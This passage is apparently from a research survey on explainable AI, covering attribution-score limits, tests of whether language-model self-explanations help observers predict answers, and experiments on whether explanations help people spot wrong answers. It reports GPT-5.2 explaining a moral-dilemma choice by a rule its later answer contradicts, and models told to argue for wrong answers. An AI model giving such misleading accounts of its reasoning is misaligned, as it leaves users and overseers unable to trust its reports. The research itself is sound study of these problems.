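The proof constructs a model with any chosen behavior near x and any chosen score s. The model depends on only one input, so linearity reduces the problem to the one-input case. Outside a small range around x, the function's values can be chosen so that its average over the baseline equals f(x) − s, and completeness then makes the score equal s. A model that rises near x and one that falls near x can therefore have identical scores, so a rule that uses only the scores can't distinguish them.

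This worst-case result shows that the scores guarantee nothing by themselves, but trained models might rarely resemble model B. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on five tables of data and three image sets. They used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always about as accurate as guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, probably because the questions concerned small changes. No method did much better than guessing on images, but each feature was a single pixel, which is harder to judge than a whole watermark.

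### Replacing a word

The theorem assumes continuous inputs, but a language model's inputs are tokens, which are discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proof also works for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. Whether the limit matters for text therefore depends on the question being asked.

If a text has one word and the baseline is the empty text, f(x) − f(0) is exactly how much deleting the word lowers the score. With several words, the value a complete method assigns to a word can differ from the effect of deleting it. In the earlier example, "not bad", the Shapley value of "bad" was −0.5, although deleting "bad" lowers the score by 2.

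The problem fully applies to replacing a word, because there are thousands of possible replacements. If a review scores 2 with the word "good" and 0 with a blank in its place, "good" gets an attribution of 2, but we can't tell from that whether "decent" would give 1 or 3. Users of a chat assistant often have questions like this, such as whether its advice would change if the patient were 60 instead of 40. Large language models are surely flexible enough to meet the theorem's last condition, so the limit should apply to them too. How often the limit causes wrong predictions in practice is untested, because the experiments did not include language models.

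The theorem restricts only what an observer can learn from the scores. Anyone who can run the model on the changed input can see what happens. To find out whether a feature matters, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values of it and checking whether the output ever moves. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, the chance of detecting an effect is

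1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect that counts and δ is the size of the range. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the inner bracket is 0.6, so five runs find the effect with a probability of 92%. There are no false alarms, because a feature that has no effect never moves the output. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, the same question takes about 20,000 runs.

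Testing how one replaced word changes the model's answer therefore takes only one new run, or a few if the model's answers vary. Explanations would be most valuable for the many inputs that nobody has time to run. A written explanation has an advantage here because it can state a rule, such as "I would recommend this to anyone over 50". The theorem doesn't cover such explanations, so only experiments can show whether they help.

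### People predicting classifiers

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The study used two classifiers. One labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

LIME showed weights for the most important words or features. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the presence of a certain word makes the prediction very likely. The prototype method used a classifier that compares each input with stored examples, and showed the closest example. The decision-boundary method showed a series of edits that would reverse the prediction. A fifth method, the composite, combined all four.

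In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the classifier's prediction, and predicted what the classifier would output on an edited version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the classifier was wrong as often as it was right, so students who always gave the correct label would have scored 50% in the forward test.

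The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data, so the same responses appear twice.

| Method | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
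| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on census records and the prototype method in the counterfactual test produced statistically significant changes. With 20 comparisons, one such result would be expected by chance. However, the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

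The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next answer right. They rated LIME and the composite highest for both kinds of data, but the composite did not clearly help with either.

In one failure, the explanation relied on a word that the edit replaced. The classifier had labeled a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes a positive prediction likely. The edited version began with "a teary film", so the rule no longer applied, and students had no way to tell that the prediction would become negative. With all the methods together, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

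### Simple models with visible workings

Simpler models might be easier to predict than complex models with explanations, but the amount of calculation they require also matters. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people worked out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

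*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the weights, for example $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the model's prediction. All versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behavior came from the presentation.

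People guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw all eight weights of the larger model guessed worst, behind people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not help people catch its mistakes. One made-up apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it far too high. People who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who didn't. When a note in a later experiment pointed out the unusual layout, the difference almost disappeared, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the layout.

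### Measuring the gain for language models

A chat assistant can generate explanations of its answers, but it has no short list of weights to show. Researchers mostly test these explanations using counterfactual simulatability, which resembles Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. A model answers a question and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer to a related question, once without the explanation and once with it.

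Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report the result as a normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (A_with − A_without)/(1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, which means that they removed 30% of the errors on balance. A rise from 50% to 56% gives only 0.12. A negative gain means that the observer would have done better without the explanations.

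Planted-hint tests stop being useful once the hints no longer change models' answers, while this measure works for any model whose answers are not already fully predictable. However, it depends on the choice of related questions. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be faithful, but it doesn't show what the model would say about a dollar bill's weight.

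To avoid such questions, they used pairs of real records that differed in one or two features. Their seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, for 7,000 in all, and every question had two possible answers. They studied 18 instruction-tuned models released in 2025. The observers were five other language models or members of the same group.

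### Eighteen models and their explanations

Explanations improved predictions for every model, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows seven of the models. An explanation counted as highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
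| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, usefulness showed no consistent trend. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain, 36.5%. For the Qwen models, the explanation given to the user was more useful than the reasoning trace, perhaps because the traces were about five times as long. An analysis of training checkpoints from another model, Olmo 3, suggests that explanations may become more useful during post-training.

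Gains varied between datasets, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, whereas a reader who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would drive on.

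The roughly 5% to 15% of explanations classed as highly misleading may include some that only failed to help, because the definition doesn't require that the observers were right before they read the explanation. Some models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so an observer who knew each model's most common answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Most of the shortfall from a 100% gain therefore has other causes.

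### Does the model know something others don't?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help an observer predict its behavior more than plausible explanations from another source. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain.

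In one pair of questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the person's short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized the low salary, junior position, age and education. The second question described someone with more education and more years at the company, and the models gave different answers. All five observers predicted the model's answer to this question correctly when they saw its own explanation and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

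Mayne and colleagues take the advantage of a model's own explanations over those of other models as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. Li and colleagues' experiments with Qwen also support this view. But the advantage is a small part of the total gain. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, so other models' explanations provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit. The share was even higher in the other families. Most of the gain apparently comes from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. These reasons are useful for prediction, but a high gain is weak evidence that an explanation describes what happened inside the model.

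Explanations helped partly by correcting the observers' habit of expecting the model's answer to change too often. When a record changed but the answer stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases. With an explanation, they did so in 12% to 20%. Telling observers that the answer usually stays the same might have produced some of this improvement.

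Better observers also gained less from explanations. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini was more accurate without explanations than Qwen was with them. The normalized gains, which divide each gain by the room for improvement, were 34% and 23%, so they also depend on the observer.

### Observers that solve the task themselves

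A language model used as an observer may ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this when language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test cases were classifier errors, so always choosing the correct label would have scored 50%. Given only the task description and the class names, the observers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have chosen the same wrong label as the classifier in at least 40% of its errors.

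Explanations of three kinds (attributions, written reasons, and concepts found inside the classifier) then added only small gains for three of the four observers. The pattern reversed for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were clearest on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the observers did less well on their own. Explicitly telling the observers to imitate another model generally lowered their scores.

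One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the observer has to learn from the examples and explanations, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what a label stands for. When Poché and colleagues tried this, a fake explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon", beat every real concept-based method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

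The shortcut is less of a problem for Mayne and colleagues, who subtract the accuracy observers reach without explanations and so remove whatever observers can work out alone. Knowing the correct answer would also have been a poor guide to the models' answers, since the 18 models were right only 57% to 58% of the time when their stated confidence was high or medium.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned attribution scores into sentences and gave them to a language model that had to predict answers to changed questions. Of these explanations, those that named only the most influential sentence of the source text helped most, more than those that combined sentences with individual tokens. When a language model rewrote the evidence as fluent prose, the gains were very small. As with Hase and Bansal's ratings, explanations that read well did not necessarily help with prediction.

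### Twenty-eight human observers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions that require general knowledge. Each volunteer saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation.

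Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each phase had about 700 predictions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, so the true change in accuracy could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 7 points.

The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a convincing detail led volunteers to guess wrong. For example, one read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

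Language models in the same study seemed to benefit far more. With explanations, GPT-3.5's average accuracy as an observer rose by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and each refusal counted as an error. In one condition with GPT-3.5, the share of questions it attempted rose from 57% to 91%, and overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. Replacing each refusal with a coin toss would have made overall accuracy about 69% without explanations and 85% with them, about half the original gain.

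The language model's predictions also matched the volunteers' in only about 60% of cases, when random guessing would give 50%. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human observers in this kind of test.

### How far the two studies conflict

The studies' measurements conflict less than their headline claims do. Mayne and colleagues' gains of 11% to 37% correspond to rises of 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy, and only about 5 points for their two strongest observers. A true gain of 5 points for people would be compatible with Hong and Roth's result and close to the small benefit in Yin and Neubig's study of GPT-2.

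The tasks also differ. When only one or two features of a record change, an explanation that names the decisive features is often enough to predict the next answer, but a follow-up question about general knowledge may depend on facts that the explanation never mentioned, as with the pea and the dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues' own results support this. On questions about social stereotypes, which did not come from tables, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

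The old finding that explanations add little to simulatability therefore holds only in part for instruction-tuned models. Explanations clearly help language models predict yes/no decisions about records, but the only test with people found little or no benefit. Neither study covers longer answers, for which a correct prediction is harder to define. Giving Mayne and colleagues' pairs of questions to people would show whether the results differ because of the observer or the task. The experiment should also record people's confidence, because the volunteers became much surer of their predictions without becoming much better at them.

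## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Someone who asks a chat assistant a question has to decide whether to accept the answer, and rarely needs to predict the next one. An explanation can help by leading people to accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones. It can also make them more trusting, so that they accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

A little algebra shows why experiments on this question can seem to disagree. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that people accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. If people only have to judge whether each answer is right, their accuracy is

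p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − w)

Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept a model's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Their accuracy then rises by 8 points if the model is right 90% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by 4 points if it is right 30% of the time. In none of these cases have people become better at recognizing errors. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

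### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier evidence that explanations improve decisions. The models in those studies were much more accurate than the people using them. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a model's help. The model alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation.

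Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a model's errors, using tasks on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, with about 100 in each condition. In two tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative, with advice from a classifier that was right 84% of the time. The third task used 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The model answered 65% of these correctly, and people without help had answered 67% correctly in a pilot study. In the review tasks, participants earned five cents for each correct decision and a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, so accepting every recommendation would not earn them the bonus.

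The comparison group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words selected by LIME, either for the recommended label alone or for both labels. No software at the time could explain the LSAT answers sensibly, so one of the researchers prepared arguments of one or two sentences, including arguments for wrong answers.

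People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence score did better than either the model or people alone on all three tasks. For beer reviews, they reached 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people alone. Adding highlights for the recommended label gave 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

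A gain on the model's right recommendations and a loss on its wrong ones can cancel out even when the model is usually right. At 84% accuracy, the loss has to be about five times as large as the gain to leave the total unchanged. This is possible because people already accept most right recommendations, which leaves little room for improvement.

Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its recommendation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these errors were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned after each review whether they had been right, came to trust the model less.

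Few people seem to have used the explanations to look for errors. In a sample of written comments, only 5% described checking the model's reasoning, while 9% described using the highlights to read faster. People also liked some explanations that did not improve their decisions. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw human-written highlights found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the group that saw highlights was not significantly more accurate.

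### What the meta-analyses compare

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, and its conclusion about explanations depends on the comparison group. When researchers compare people who see a recommendation with an explanation to people who have no help, the measured effect includes the value of the recommendation itself. Comparing them with people who see the recommendation alone measures what the explanation adds.

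Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that people performed better with explained recommendations, but that adding explanations to the recommendations had no effect. For classification tasks, Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, also found that people did better with explained advice, and that the explanations were not the main reason. The results varied with the studies' risk of bias, meaning design weaknesses that could distort their outcomes.

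Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. Providing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference. Combinations worked best when people were more accurate than the AI on their own.

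Explanations may help in some experiments and hurt in others, leaving an average effect near zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed studies of whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Among attempts to improve this, it counted seven positive results, five negative ones and six with no explicit effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that most experiments on reliance have used specialized models such as classifiers, so their average effect may not apply to chat assistants.

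### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on high-school graduates who could follow an argument but probably could not solve the problems themselves. The problems came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry with answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

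There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of that trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was right.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from these figures:

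w = 1 − (2 · accuracy − a)

For the answer alone, the calculated rate of accepting wrong answers is 1 − (2 × 0.538 − 0.609), or about 53%. The paper also reports this rate directly, and its figures differ from the calculated ones by at most slightly more than one percentage point. "False trust" in the table is the paper's own measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
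|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers only partly support this. With a trace or a one-sided explanation, people accepted slightly more wrong answers than with the answer alone, but they also accepted many more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong. By the paper's own measure, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer.

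The trace also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did. With the answer alone, people accepted right answers 8 points more often than wrong ones. With either the trace or the two-sided explanation, the gap was 21 points. But people accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, with the two-sided explanation than with the trace. That would be an advantage where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

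The differences in how often people accepted wrong answers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Each figure comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 7 points. The rise from 53% to 58% and the fall to 47% could both easily be due to chance. People accepted right answers about 15 points more often with a trace, which is a little more than twice the standard error, but this calculation treats the judgments as independent even though each person made several.

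People's ratings were again a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them judge answers. They most often said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (83% of cases), although a different model had written it afterwards. They said this least often about the actual reasoning trace (56.5%). When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace apparently served as a warning, since most of the answers that came with one were wrong.

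### An explanation that raised accuracy

Explanations did much better in an experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, chosen so that six answers were right and four were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the model's answer. Each of the other students also saw the model's explanation, an expert's explanation taken from Bansal and colleagues' materials, or the probability the model gave to each option. An error counts as corrected in the table if the student rejected the model's answer and chose the right one.

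| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw the model's explanations scored higher than the model's 60%. They accepted more right answers and also corrected more errors, so greater trust alone can't explain their better scores. They still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

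The experiment was small, and it had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much better the students did than they would have alone. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests that at least one is a mistake. However, a 24-point difference in accuracy, with 200 answers per group, is unlikely to be due to chance. Clear explanations may also have helped some students understand the question itself, which could account for some of the gain. The researchers, most of them based in Israel, required sufficient English but did not test it.

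The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The 100 participants were right 24.6% of the time without help and 53.5% to 60.5% with a model's answer. Explanations, heat maps and probabilities made no significant difference. People who saw written explanations accepted 84.2% of the model's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its errors. People who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% of the right answers and corrected 37.5% of the errors, but these differences were not significant either.

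In a separate experiment, 27 people saw the model's answer to each puzzle and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, then changed little, to 48.8%, after the explanation. Their average confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers, who tried to predict GPT-4's answers, also gained much more confidence than accuracy.

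Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit questions written in words better than visual puzzles, where readers have to translate the explanation back into shapes. They acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause, because the two tasks also used different models and explanations of different quality.

Other experiments have found no clear effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on another model's recommendations. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that written and visual explanations did not significantly change appropriate reliance, but showing the AI's level of certainty significantly improved it.

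### Explanations compared with source texts

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on errors when they compared explanations with the text an answer came from. Their 162 participants checked 15 facts, such as a study's location or main finding, that a language model had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as most relevant, and a third saw only an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model.

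The rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers follow from the reported accuracy and overall acceptance, with p = 0.7:

| Support | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they reached it in very different ways. People who saw explanations accepted almost every right answer but missed most of the errors. They were as confident as the other groups and trusted the model more. The problem was worse for answers that summarized several points than for simple facts such as a location.

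The design probably made the explanations more misleading than usual. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people mistake one-sided advocacy for an independent check and can't look at the article themselves. More generally, explanations written to persuade can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people trusted wrong answers with such explanations almost as much as right answers.

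Kim and colleagues compared the effects of explanations and source links. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes/no questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant. Half the answers were wrong. ChatGPT had written the explanations, and the links came from a search assistant. Each person saw all eight combinations of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links.

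| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The accuracy column averages the results for right and wrong answers. With no support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations increased acceptance of both kinds of answer. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

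The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links from a chat assistant. Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain all of that difference.

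Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted wrong answers with inconsistent explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent ones. Only three of the 12 questions had inconsistent explanations, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. Still, the result resembles the one for confusing traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Visible flaws in an explanation can help people reject a wrong answer, so polishing the prose could remove a useful warning.

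### Why the results differ

The next table puts the four experiments on a common scale. The figures for Cohen and colleagues come from the LSAT task and count an error as caught only if the student also found the right answer. Those for Palod and colleagues are for the one-sided explanation, and those for Kim and colleagues are for answers without sources. The comparison group saw only the answer, except in Irons and colleagues' experiment, where it saw retrieved paragraphs.

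| Experiment | Model's accuracy | Right answers accepted: comparison | Right answers accepted: explanation | Errors caught: comparison | Errors caught: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | 50% | 61% | 75% | 47% | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | 67% | 78% | 22% | 17% |
| Irons and colleagues | 70% | 84% | 98% | 81% | 40% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 60% | 63% | 89% | 28% | 48% |

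In all four experiments, people accepted more right answers when they saw an explanation, but in three of them they also caught fewer errors. The old finding that explanations can increase over-reliance therefore holds for instruction-tuned models, though the LSAT result shows that they don't always do so.

The model's error rate can't account for the exception. It affects overall accuracy, but these figures are given separately for right and wrong answers. Frequent errors might make people more suspicious, but only if they find out about them, and Kim and colleagues didn't tell participants whether answers were right.

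Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether people can check its argument. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone, because they rarely let people verify the answer. Suppose a model's explanation for why 8,633 is not prime is that it equals 89 × 97. Anyone can confirm this with one multiplication, even if the model found the answer another way. If the explanation is instead that the number fails an advanced test for primes, most readers can only decide whether to believe it.

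Much of the evidence fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of an explanation with the text. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw explanations could not open the article, and most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not work through the problems themselves. Sources helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment because they gave people something to check.

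But people who can check an explanation may still be misled by it. Bansal and colleagues' participants also had the full review or LSAT question in front of them, and explanations still made them worse at catching errors on two of the three tasks. One reason may be that few of them tried to check the model's reasoning. Another may be how the researchers obtained explanations for wrong answers. In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task, a person wrote arguments to support wrong options. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a given wrong answer was correct, and Irons and colleagues told their model to justify whatever answer it received. ChatGPT-5, by contrast, explained answers it had chosen itself. A model that explains its own mistake may write out the step that went wrong, while an argument for an assigned answer can avoid the weak point. An experiment could test this idea directly by showing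 people the same wrong answers with both kinds of explanation, but none of the experiments here did so.

Developers can also make explanations easier to check. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divides a reasoning trace into self-contained steps that users can verify and correct individually. Users rated this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace. But explanations that people like have often failed to improve their decisions, so researchers still need to test how many errors people find with this format.

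The last possibility is to show both sides, which Bansal and colleagues tried with highlights for the positive and the negative label. In their pilot study, people over-relied on the model less than they did with one-sided highlights, but they did slightly worse overall. An adaptive version showed both sides only when the model's confidence was below its median, as it was for seven of its eight errors on each set of reviews. People became less likely to accept those uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation doesn't tell people the right answer, and the adaptive version showed no opposing evidence when the model was confident but wrong.

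Arguments on both sides also have a drawback when the model is usually right. Suppose the acceptance rates from Palod and colleagues' experiment stayed the same for a model that was right 90% of the time. People would then judge 59% of its answers correctly with the answer alone, 66% with arguments for and against, and 73% with the reasoning trace. People who accepted every answer without reading any explanation would be right 90% of the time, but they would catch none of the model's errors.

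## Do explanations help people find hidden faults in a model?

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether it has learned a shortcut that works in testing but fails elsewhere, such as diagnosing knee arthritis from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. The model's answers would look excellent on test images from the same hospital, but an explanation could expose the fault by showing that the diagnosis depends on the tag. To test whether explanations do this in practice, researchers plant a known fault in a model and check whether anyone finds it.

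### Four bugs in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of bug. For the first, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had the sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network matched 97% of them to the animal they had appeared with in training, so it had learned the backgrounds. The saliency maps from 13 of the 15 methods reflected this, with a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 to an ideal map that gives all the credit to the background, where 1 means identical. The other two methods scored below 0.1.

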